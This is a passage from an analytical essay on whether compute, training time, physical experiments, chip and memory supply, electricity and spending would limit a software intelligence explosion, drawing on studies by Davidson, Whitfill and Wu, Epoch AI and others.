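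Some ways to improve AI, such as building better tools around a finished model, need few large experiments. A shortage of compute is therefore unlikely to halt progress completely, because one of these methods could lead to superintelligence even if those that need large experiments were blocked. The shortage would also change what improves first, favouring whatever researchers can test with little compute over new basic designs. However, the methods that need little compute may have less room for improvement.

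Davidson's most far-reaching reply is that better algorithms increase the supply of experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles *F* at any value of σ. Effort would again rise in proportion to *A*, and the condition for an explosion would go back to r > 1.

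A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count. Each of these takes perhaps 1% of a company's total compute, a sizeable fraction of what the largest models use. Better algorithms improve the largest models as well as the test models, so tests need just as much compute to stay near the frontier, and a company with a fixed number of chips can still run only about a hundred at a time. The company could avoid this limit for a while by keeping its best model at the same level of ability and using better algorithms to reduce the compute each test needs, but it would then have more AI researchers without having smarter ones.

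Davidson responds that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. He adds that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run. This historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies hired many more researchers over the same period, and the growth of the largest runs may have produced much of the improvement that people attribute to algorithms.

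He ends with a best guess for ρ between −0.2 and 0, and a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines the explosion as an increase in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, without more hardware. If algorithms now improve threefold a year and φ is 0, a ceiling of 32 would allow at most a 36-fold improvement in the first year, and a ceiling of 1,000 at most about an 1,100-fold one. Reaching 100,000-fold would take a ρ even closer to 0, slower-growing difficulty (with φ at 0.5, the ceiling of 1,000 would be enough) or experiments that need less compute. The upper half of his range therefore depends heavily on experiments needing less compute.

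### What four companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies themselves. They put the CES function into the law of motion and worked out when efficiency would grow explosively on fixed chips, once AI can fully replace human researchers:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
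|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, research effort cannot exceed its ceiling, so growth accelerates only if each discovery makes the next one much easier. If that were the case, a constant team of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When σ equals 1, extra thinking counts only in proportion to its weight, 1 − α. When σ is above 1, compute no longer affects the condition, which becomes the familiar r > 1. These conditions assume that better algorithms multiply the number of researchers but don't change the supply of experiments.

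The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu could not vary the companies' inputs, so they inferred σ from how the companies responded to prices. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for its research, then

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ · ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

where *H* is the number of staff, *w* their pay and *p* the price of compute. The slope is σ. If pay rises by 10% relative to compute and the company uses about 25% more compute per employee, σ is roughly 2.5.

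The first version uses compute itself as the input and gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute and multiplied by a factor for how well small tests predict large ones. This gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is within the margin of error of 0. If σ were 0, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

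The two versions disagree because arithmetic operations became much cheaper relative to pay, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. As operations got cheaper, companies bought so many more of them that compute took a growing share of spending, which is how buyers behave when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But the largest models grew faster than operations got cheaper, so the price of a test at 1% of their size rose relative to pay. Companies still devoted a growing share of spending to such tests, which suggests they had no alternative.

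Neither figure is strong evidence. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company and year, even though the goal is to measure the effect of changing that number. It also puts nearly the same data on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the fit looks so good. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

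Epoch AI's later estimate of the ratio is also very different. For the same company and year, it assigns about nine times as much compute to experiments and other preparation as to final runs. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since a company can count many unreleased models as training. If the ratio stayed constant over the decade, using the wrong value would not change either estimate of σ, but a rise or fall in the ratio would distort both.

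Most of the paper's robustness checks preserve the contrast between the versions. However, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, the first version's estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but it is now below 1. Taken literally, it means ρ = −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace. Its standard error is 0.10, so it is also compatible with no ceiling.

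Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the earlier findings inconclusive and suggested better tests. The most informative test would randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute research teams receive, but this is expensive. A company could lower the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour. It would be even less expensive to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, with double the compute, and with double both.

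### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Whether research needs near-frontier experiments depends on how well small tests predict what happens in large models. Some methods save the same fraction of compute at every size, so a small test is enough to measure the savings. Others are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with compute. Such a method could save half the compute in a small model and 99% in a large one.

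The standard account of past progress gave little weight to such methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted curves to hundreds of published models and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. It concluded that new methods had a negligible effect on the rate at which models gain from scale.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small models, removed well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same score. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made the models 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading language model design before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains would have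 predicted 21.7 times. Adding generous estimates for untested improvements brought the total to about 76 times, which leaves a gap of nearly 300-fold.

They then compared the designs at several sizes. The advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the LSTM grew as compute increased. For the models of 2017, they estimate a 77-fold advantage. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the gain from switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer is a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes a factor of 3.7, and its benefit also grows with scale. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, and the three factors multiply to roughly 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the gain.

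With as little compute as 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient over the same decade, which is less than the gain from better chips. The apparent growth rate also depends on which models are compared. If each year's larger Transformer is compared with an LSTM, efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year even when nobody discovers anything new.

The study extrapolates a long way from its experiments, in which the Transformers had at most 29 million adjustable numbers. Its results also depend on how well the team tuned an obsolete design. It stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress. But the two changes still account for most of the gain if the estimated difference in scaling is a quarter larger or smaller. The study also made controlled comparisons, while the earlier study relied on historical data in which compute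 and algorithms improved together, so their effects are hard to separate.

Other evidence supports this. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives another example, the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues assigned it a constant 2-fold gain, but two other studies found that the gain grows with scale, with one reporting 7-fold at 10²² operations and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰. The same note suggests that reinforcement learning works poorly in small models, because a model must succeed occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured how the benefit of reinforcement learning changes with scale.

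Small tests can also mislead in the opposite direction, by favoring methods that stop helping at larger scale. Forethought cites a study in which removing low-quality training text helped at small scale but became less useful as compute grew, until it was best to remove nothing. A laboratory that can run only small experiments could therefore adopt methods that fail at the frontier and reject ones that would have succeeded there. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones in every affordable test but better in a model nobody can yet afford to train.

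A software intelligence explosion depends on how fast algorithms improve when compute stays the same. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. If the same research effort produces about half the efficiency growth, r is also about half as large. Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 would then become roughly 0.3 to 1.1, almost entirely below the threshold. Even the 13-month rate came mostly from the Transformer, which may not have an equally powerful successor.

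Not every estimate needs this correction. Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes a cut, nearly as large as the change from 7 to 13 months, for discoveries that came with new scales of hardware, so halving it would count the same problem twice.

A deeper objection to projecting the slower rate forward is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their companies kept building larger ones. Under what Cunningham and colleagues call directed technical change, researchers with a fixed supply of compute would instead look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. They illustrate the pessimistic case with a formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute and better algorithms raise *A*. If *T* is fixed, better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*, and capability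 stops at *T*². This limit need not hold if researchers can change the kind of algorithm they look for.

Directed technical change is plausible, but nobody has seen it drive progress at the frontier. It is also uncertain whether methods that improve small training runs would lead to superintelligence or only to cheaper versions of existing models. Scale-dependence could even favour a late intelligence explosion. If AI takes over research after another large expansion of computing power, it may find many algorithms that are useless at today's scale and that human teams have not had time to explore. Forethought adds that large experiments make such algorithms easier to notice, since even a crude Transformer now beats an LSTM by a wide margin.

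Companies that train models at many sizes could measure much of this directly. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), with James Tillman and Tom Davidson, argues for publishing data that so far exist only inside those companies.

### Competition for the same chips

A company that uses AI systems as researchers needs chips to run them, carry out their experiments, train its next model and serve customers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that demand for its models was growing faster than capacity. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to decide how much of it to use for the AI researchers' thinking and how much for testing the results.

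OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. The number of tokens, or pieces of text, that its internal agents processed rose about 22-fold. OpenAI doesn't give the starting share, but a 100-fold rise means it was below 1%. The company cautions that AI use does not by itself measure research progress.

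Changes in how chips are split between AI thinking and experiments could provide evidence about σ. As algorithms improve, each unit of AI thinking takes less compute. If thinking can replace experiments, it should get a growing share of the chips. If the two are complements, a small share soon provides all the thinking that the experiments can use, and most chips should go to running experiments. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected something close to the second case, with a leading company using 5 to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% for synthetic data. OpenAI's hundredfold rise doesn't contradict this, because AI had only just become useful enough to run on such a scale. If thinking's share kept growing long after AI had taken over most research, that would be better evidence that thinking can replace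 experiments.

Companies could also move chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving its models. Moving all of the serving compute to research would have increased research compute by about two thirds, but the company would have given up its revenue. That is a one-time gain, and small compared with the orders of magnitude that an intelligence explosion requires.

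More efficient software could free more capacity than that. OpenAI credits GPT‑5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, with making several improvements to its own serving software without help. But more efficient serving mainly lets the company run more AI researchers, while many experiments consist of training new models. If AI reduces the computing power needed to run models much faster than it reduces the computing power needed to train them, the shortage of experiments will get worse as the number of researchers grows. Davidson's reply about experiments that need less computing power therefore works only if serving and training become more efficient together.

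## Waiting for training runs and physical experiments

More chips and researchers let a company do more things at once, but training a frontier model still takes months, and testing a drug still takes years. To get results like these sooner, a company has to shorten the steps that happen one after another.

### Why training takes months

The length of a training run is partly an economic choice. A company with a fixed number of chips can double the operations in a run by making it last twice as long. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

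A long run has a cost, however, because it uses the methods its developers had when they started it. Suppose that better algorithms and chips together raise efficiency at a rate *g*. For a given finishing date, a run of length *t* does an amount of work proportional to *t*, but with methods that are less efficient by a factor e^(−*gt*). The product

*t* · e^(−*gt*)

is largest when *t* = 1/*g*. By reasoning of this kind, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, concluded that runs of more than 14 to 15 months would lose to runs that started later. Epoch AI's newer figures are 3-fold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware. They give a maximum of 8.6 months, which frontier runs would reach around 2027. In an intelligence explosion, the maximum would fall. If software efficiency doubled every month on fixed chips, it would be 1/ln 2 months, or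 about 44 days.

How much a company can shorten a run by adding chips depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. A model learns in steps. In each step it processes a batch of text, and the training program calculates how to change the model's adjustable numbers to reduce its errors. The next step starts from the changed numbers, so it cannot begin early. Chips can share the work within a step, and a larger batch gives more chips something to do. But the batch only serves to estimate the best direction of change, and once that estimate is precise, more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use this approximation for the improvement from one step with batch size *b*:

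Δ*L* = Δ*L*_max / (1 + *b*_noise/*b*)

When *b* equals *b*_noise, the critical batch size, the step achieves half the largest possible improvement. Doubling the batch raises that to two thirds, so twice the computing gives only a third more progress. The critical size grows as the model improves, because smaller remaining errors take more text to detect. *LIBRA* (2026) cites a test in which enlarging the batch during training cut the number of steps for a small model by 43%, with slightly better results.

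One training recipe in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) needs about 340 million steps, which would take more than 22 years at an optimistic 2.1 seconds each. Larger batches would shorten the run but could make the model worse. Reinforcement learning also requires waiting for attempts at tasks to finish. Larger batches keep more attempts running at once, as *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) explains, but they don't shorten an attempt that takes a day.

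### Successive generations

If each new generation of AI researchers needs its own training run, these waits add up. Eth and Davidson expect them to delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In their example, a run takes two months, and then training becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that progress might not keep accelerating if the company had to shorten every run like this.

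Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration. At its median values, software has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company must also halve the length of the training run, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling is enough to double the pace of research, retraining raises the number to two, so it slows the fastest explosions the most.

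In one example, a company's software efficiency initially doubles every two months and its training runs last three months. Each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the last. The company can either find five efficiency doublings per generation and keep its runs at three months, or find six and use the sixth to halve the training time.

| Generation | Months needed if runs stay at 3 months | Months needed if each run is half as long as the last |
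|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 37.7 | 26.6 |

Shortening the runs adds two weeks to the first generation but saves eleven months over all six. If runs stay at three months, no generation can take less than that. By Ord's condition this rules out a singularity, but progress would still be extremely fast, as efficiency would grow 32-fold every three months or so. In the faster case, six generations would improve software by almost eleven orders of magnitude, about as much as Forethought's median estimate allows in total.

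The example assumes that research stops while a model trains, but in practice the two would overlap, which would save time. It also assumes that the company can start shortening its runs immediately. Forethought's spreadsheet model covers the case where full automation arrives suddenly while runs still take 100 days. With middling settings, the explosion then takes 16 months instead of 5, or 10 months if runs have already shrunk to 30 days. The spreadsheet lets new computation build on an existing run, so starting from scratch every time could take longer still.

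Some improvements don't require training a new model. A company can give an existing model better prompts and tools, fine-tune it briefly or make it run faster. If the gains were large enough, they could keep research progressing during the months of waiting, but nobody knows how much such changes could improve a model whose basic training is complete.

### The latency wall

By the sixth generation in the example, a run lasts about a day and a half. Delays inside the computer cluster might make runs that short impossible. Each layer of a neural network needs the results of the layer before it, so the chips that share a layer have to exchange their results before the next layer can start.

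Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how far these delays, or latencies, would let training grow on the chips of 2024. They assumed that one matrix multiplication, including the exchange between chips, takes at least 9 microseconds however small each chip's share of it. A training step that goes forward and back through 100 blocks of layers needs 400 such operations in sequence, or 3.6 milliseconds. Three months therefore have room for at most 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, and the usual 20 tokens of training text per adjustable number, the largest possible model has about 440 trillion adjustable numbers and takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations to train. Additional chips would not help. This is the latency wall, and its position follows the rule

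largest run ∝ (*b*/*L* × *t*_train/*t*_L)²

where *b* is the batch size, *L* the number of blocks, *t*_train the length of the run and *t*_L the delay per multiplication. Cutting the delay to a tenth, which is probably the most that anything like present technology allows, would permit runs a hundred times larger. Well before the wall, at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations on Nvidia's H100 chips, the cluster would start to lose efficiency because data could not move fast enough. In 2024 that was about two orders of magnitude beyond the largest run so far. Money may be the tighter limit, since a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

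Shorter runs hit the wall sooner because the largest feasible number of operations scales with the square of the run's duration. Halving the duration halves the number of operations a fixed cluster can perform, but it cuts the largest feasible number to a quarter. Forethought assumes in its spreadsheet that the first AGI takes 10²⁹ operations to train. A cluster that can do this in three months would hit the wall when its runs shrank to about nine hours. Latency would start leaving chips idle when runs shrank to about three and a half days, so the run of a day and a half would be possible but wasteful. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimate could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and these durations could be wrong by as much.

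Later measurements suggest that the latency wall is further away. The 2024 baseline assumed that the critical batch size grows only with about the sixth root of training compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule that another team derived from experiments, in which the critical batch size grows faster, with the amount of training text to the power 0.47. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the number of steps needed to reach a given performance hardly depends on model size. Putting the 0.47 rule into the 2024 formula, and letting networks get deeper as they grow, moves the wall for a three-month run beyond 10³⁴ operations. This rough calculation extrapolates the rule to more than a million times as much text as the 2025 paper used. Even so, latency is unlikely to stop progress soon after AGI.

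### Experiments in the physical world

Physical experiments take a minimum amount of time that better reasoning cannot remove. Even a brilliant idea for a drug needs days or weeks of synthesis, weeks or months of toxicity tests, years of clinical trials and decades of observation, according to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every twenty minutes in ideal conditions, and human cells in a dish often take about a day. Engineers can shorten a test of how a metal deforms under load by heating the metal, but they then have to assume it would fail the same way at its working temperature.

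More samples in an experiment help in the same limited way as more text in a training batch. A trial with more patients measures a drug's effect more precisely and may record enough heart attacks to allow a conclusion sooner, but it cannot reveal within one year a side effect that takes five years to appear.

Genewein and colleagues call this limit the embodied bottleneck. An AI could propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms as fast as it can compute, but confirming them would take as long as the physical experiments do. Chemical reactions and moving heavy objects take time, and organisms and weather systems are too complex to simulate accurately for long.

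In their account, the bottleneck slows the growth of intelligence itself only if AI must form concepts absent from human writing and test them against reality. Progress towards superintelligence could then slow to the pace of empirical science. Whether AI needs such concepts is a separate dispute. If it does not, the bottleneck would limit what a superintelligence could find out about the world but would not prevent anyone from building one.

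Empirical science can also speed up. Simulation can replace a test when scientists know the rules and have enough computing power to run it. Better-chosen experiments reduce the number of rounds, and robots can run thousands of tests in parallel. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that there are so many possible hypotheses that most will fail, however intelligent the scientist proposing them. That is a good reason to expect many experiments, but many of them could run at the same time.

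### Six rounds in a robotic laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots in Boston to look for cheaper mixtures for making proteins without living cells (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). The model designed experiments, the robots carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next round.

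In six months the system completed six rounds and tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The cost of producing a fluorescent test protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous best of $698, and the yield per litre rose by 27%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives larger totals of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. It also reports that reaching the record low cost took three rounds and two months once the model had access to a computer, the web and relevant papers.

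The project tested almost 5,000 mixtures per round but completed only one round a month. The reactions were meant to incubate for 20 hours, so six rounds in sequence needed about five days of incubation, but they took about six months. People had to prepare and load reagents, order new ones and improve the process between rounds, and the robots were sometimes busy with other work. Automation could remove much of this delay without making any reaction faster. It would do much less to shorten a five-year clinical trial, where most of the time is spent waiting for effects in patients.

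The result is weaker evidence of how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed. The model received its new tools and a rival team's paper at about the same time as the laboratory switched to a better DNA template and cell extract, so nobody can separate the effects of these changes. The project also covered only one protein and one production system.

### Which routes need a laboratory

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes software research as entirely virtual and delayed mainly by training runs. Recursive improvement through software therefore needs no physical experiments. Combining many AI systems into a more capable group doesn't need them either, and nor would a new learning method, unless that method had to learn from the physical world. Scaling up existing methods takes more chips but does not have to wait for new scientific discoveries.

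Better chip technology depends on physical experiments. AI can do the design work on a computer, but somebody has to test new materials and manufacturing processes on real hardware. Davidson and colleagues add that this makes it harder to give AI automatic feedback on such work, so they expect AI to take over chip research later than software research.

AI could thus become superhuman in mathematics, programming and AI research without waiting for physical experiments, but medicine is harder. By the standard of Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence should need only about a year for a problem that occupies a large team of experts for ten years. If the problem includes a five-year clinical trial, a system could not meet that standard just by thinking faster. It would have to find a reliable way to do without the trial.

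## The supply of chips, memory, electricity and money

Scaling requires new chips, and so does a company that runs short of compute for experiments, though a software intelligence explosion might not. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. How long this growth can last depends on electricity grids, investors and a small number of factories.

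### From order to running chip

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes a supply chain that can grow only as fast as its slowest stage. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of wired silicon, a process called CoWoS packaging.

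Epoch AI estimates that wafer production takes place about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Chips can therefore be running five to seven months after they are ordered if TSMC has spare capacity and a building with power is ready, but adding capacity takes much longer.

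Packaging ran short first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that in late 2024 and early 2025 four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's output of CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology. TSMC responded by raising capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Estimates of future capacity differ. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives more than 106,000 in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, while TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) gives 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028.

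The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to want about 180,000 wafers a month from TSMC in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If the capacity figures are for the end of each year and growth is even, both estimates imply average capacity of about 165,000 in 2027, 8% below demand. Other companies can fill some of the gap. DIGITIMES expects similar packaging work at Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor to grow 5.5-fold in 2027, mostly for server processors that would otherwise compete with AI chips for space at TSMC.

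As the packaging shortage eased in 2025, memory became scarce. The four designers used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of that year, and all three suppliers have effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Each new chip also needs more memory than the last. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. Memory now makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

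Memory makers can convert standard memory lines to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but this leaves much less standard memory for other buyers. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports that HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer capacity as standard memory, and that the next generation may take nearly four times as much. Prices for phones, cars and game consoles have already risen.

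The processor wafers themselves were easier to get in 2025, when the four designers used only about 12% of the most advanced production and could outbid phone makers for more. That reserve is shrinking because the newest AI chips all use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, cited by The Decoder, expected demand for that process to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026. AI accounts for just under 60% of 3-nanometre wafers this year and could account for 86% in 2027. If AI then took every remaining wafer, its supply would grow by only about a sixth. Further growth would need new factories, and SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two years.

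Memory is probably the tightest limit at the end of 2026. Its makers are sold out, while packaging supply is approaching balance with demand and 3-nanometre wafers can still be moved from phone chips to AI chips. Processor wafers could become the tighter limit during 2027. Both memory and processor factories need ASML's EUV machines, and ASML sold only 44 of them in 2024, according to its annual report. Chipmaking equipment used to take three to six months to arrive and now takes up to eight, according to Tom's Hardware. By July, TSMC expected its expansion to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it first estimated. The supply of networking equipment, which connects the finished chips, also has to keep pace, though Epoch AI leaves it out of its component figures.

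So far these shortages have raised prices and slowed growth without stopping it. An earthquake or blockade in Taiwan could have a much larger effect, cutting off most new AI chips for as long as it took to rebuild or replace TSMC's factories there, although chips already in data centres would keep running. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers, mostly in Taiwan, and does all of its own advanced packaging there, so even wafers from its Arizona factory have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging.

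Companies can also get more from the chips they have. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the raw computing power behind it grew only 2.6-fold. Like other efficiency gains in running finished models, this increases the number of AI agents that can work as researchers more than the number of experiments they can run.

### Electricity

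An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and the data centres that house such chips together draw tens of gigawatts. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the IEA expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that AI facilities account for about 75% of the increase.

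A thousand terawatt-hours would be only about 3% of the world's electricity, so the difficulty is delivering enough of it to the right place in time. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers plan far more data centres than the grids can now support. A company can fill a finished data hall with chips in weeks but may have to wait years for a new transmission line. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that renewable power projects take one to five years to build and that transmission lines can take three to five times longer.

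Some American data centre developers are bypassing the grid by burning gas on site. The IEA estimates that reliable on-site supply requires generating capacity 30 to 70% above the data centre's demand. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025, so the IEA doubts that on-site generation is always faster than connecting to the grid. It expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

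Construction has still been quick. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres by satellite, and their combined capacity rose about tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. They should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete. The agency nevertheless lists grid connections, advanced packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth, and says shortages of the last three have lowered its forecast.

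How much would that forecast slow the growth of computing power? In an earlier projection, the IEA had the electricity use of AI-focused data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030. The best chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year, which over five years gives

3 × 1.4⁵ ≈ 16

or about 1.7 times as much computing each year. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is about threefold growth. But the method seems to err on the low side. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, so the same calculation gives only 2.1-fold growth for a year in which computing power actually tripled. If the gap stayed the same size, the IEA's projection would allow growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

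With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute would then grow by a factor of 5 to 7.5 a year instead of about 11. Progress would continue after this one-time slowdown. Electricity could set a tighter limit for a single company that wants all its chips on one site, but Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

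### How long spending can keep growing

More spending can increase the supply of both chips and power stations, and companies are now spending a great deal. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year before. Over the first nine months of the year, their spending equalled 2.3% of American output, up from 1.33% in 2025. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending by all companies at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

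Genewein and colleagues take 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware spending from the past decade, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could doubt it will last. Simple arithmetic supports the sceptic. Let AI spending start at 1% of world output in 2026, and let world output grow by 5% a year in money terms. After *t* years the share is

1% × (2.5 / 1.05)ᵗ

The table compares this with growth of 70% a year, roughly the pace the largest cloud companies kept up before 2026.

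| Year | Share of world output if spending grows 2.5-fold a year | If it grows 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% | 1% |
| 2027 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 2028 | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| 2029 | 13% | 4.2% |
| 2030 | 32% | 6.9% |
| 2031 | 77% | 11% |

The world invests about a quarter of its output in houses, roads, machines and everything else it builds. If AI spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass that level after 3.7 years, in 2030. At 1.7-fold a year, it would take until 2033. The faster pace could therefore continue for perhaps two or three more years, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster. The IEA seems to expect an earlier slowdown. It projects a further $4 trillion of investment linked to data centres by 2030, or about $1 trillion a year over four years, whereas analysts expect the five largest American spenders alone to exceed $1 trillion in 2027.

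For a while, the leading AI developers can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In its example, two companies that start with 20% and grow their compute a third faster than the world does double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple their compute each year would then require total spending to more than double every year, even with better chips.

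Computing power would keep growing after spending stopped growing. Suppose the combined computing power of the chips added each year has been rising 2.5-fold annually, and spending then stays flat. A dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, a little less than Genewein and colleagues assume. If nobody retires old chips, total computing power grows 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, and growth then slows gradually towards 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. But the very fast growth in compute that has driven so much of AI progress would end.

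### Whether revenue can pay for it

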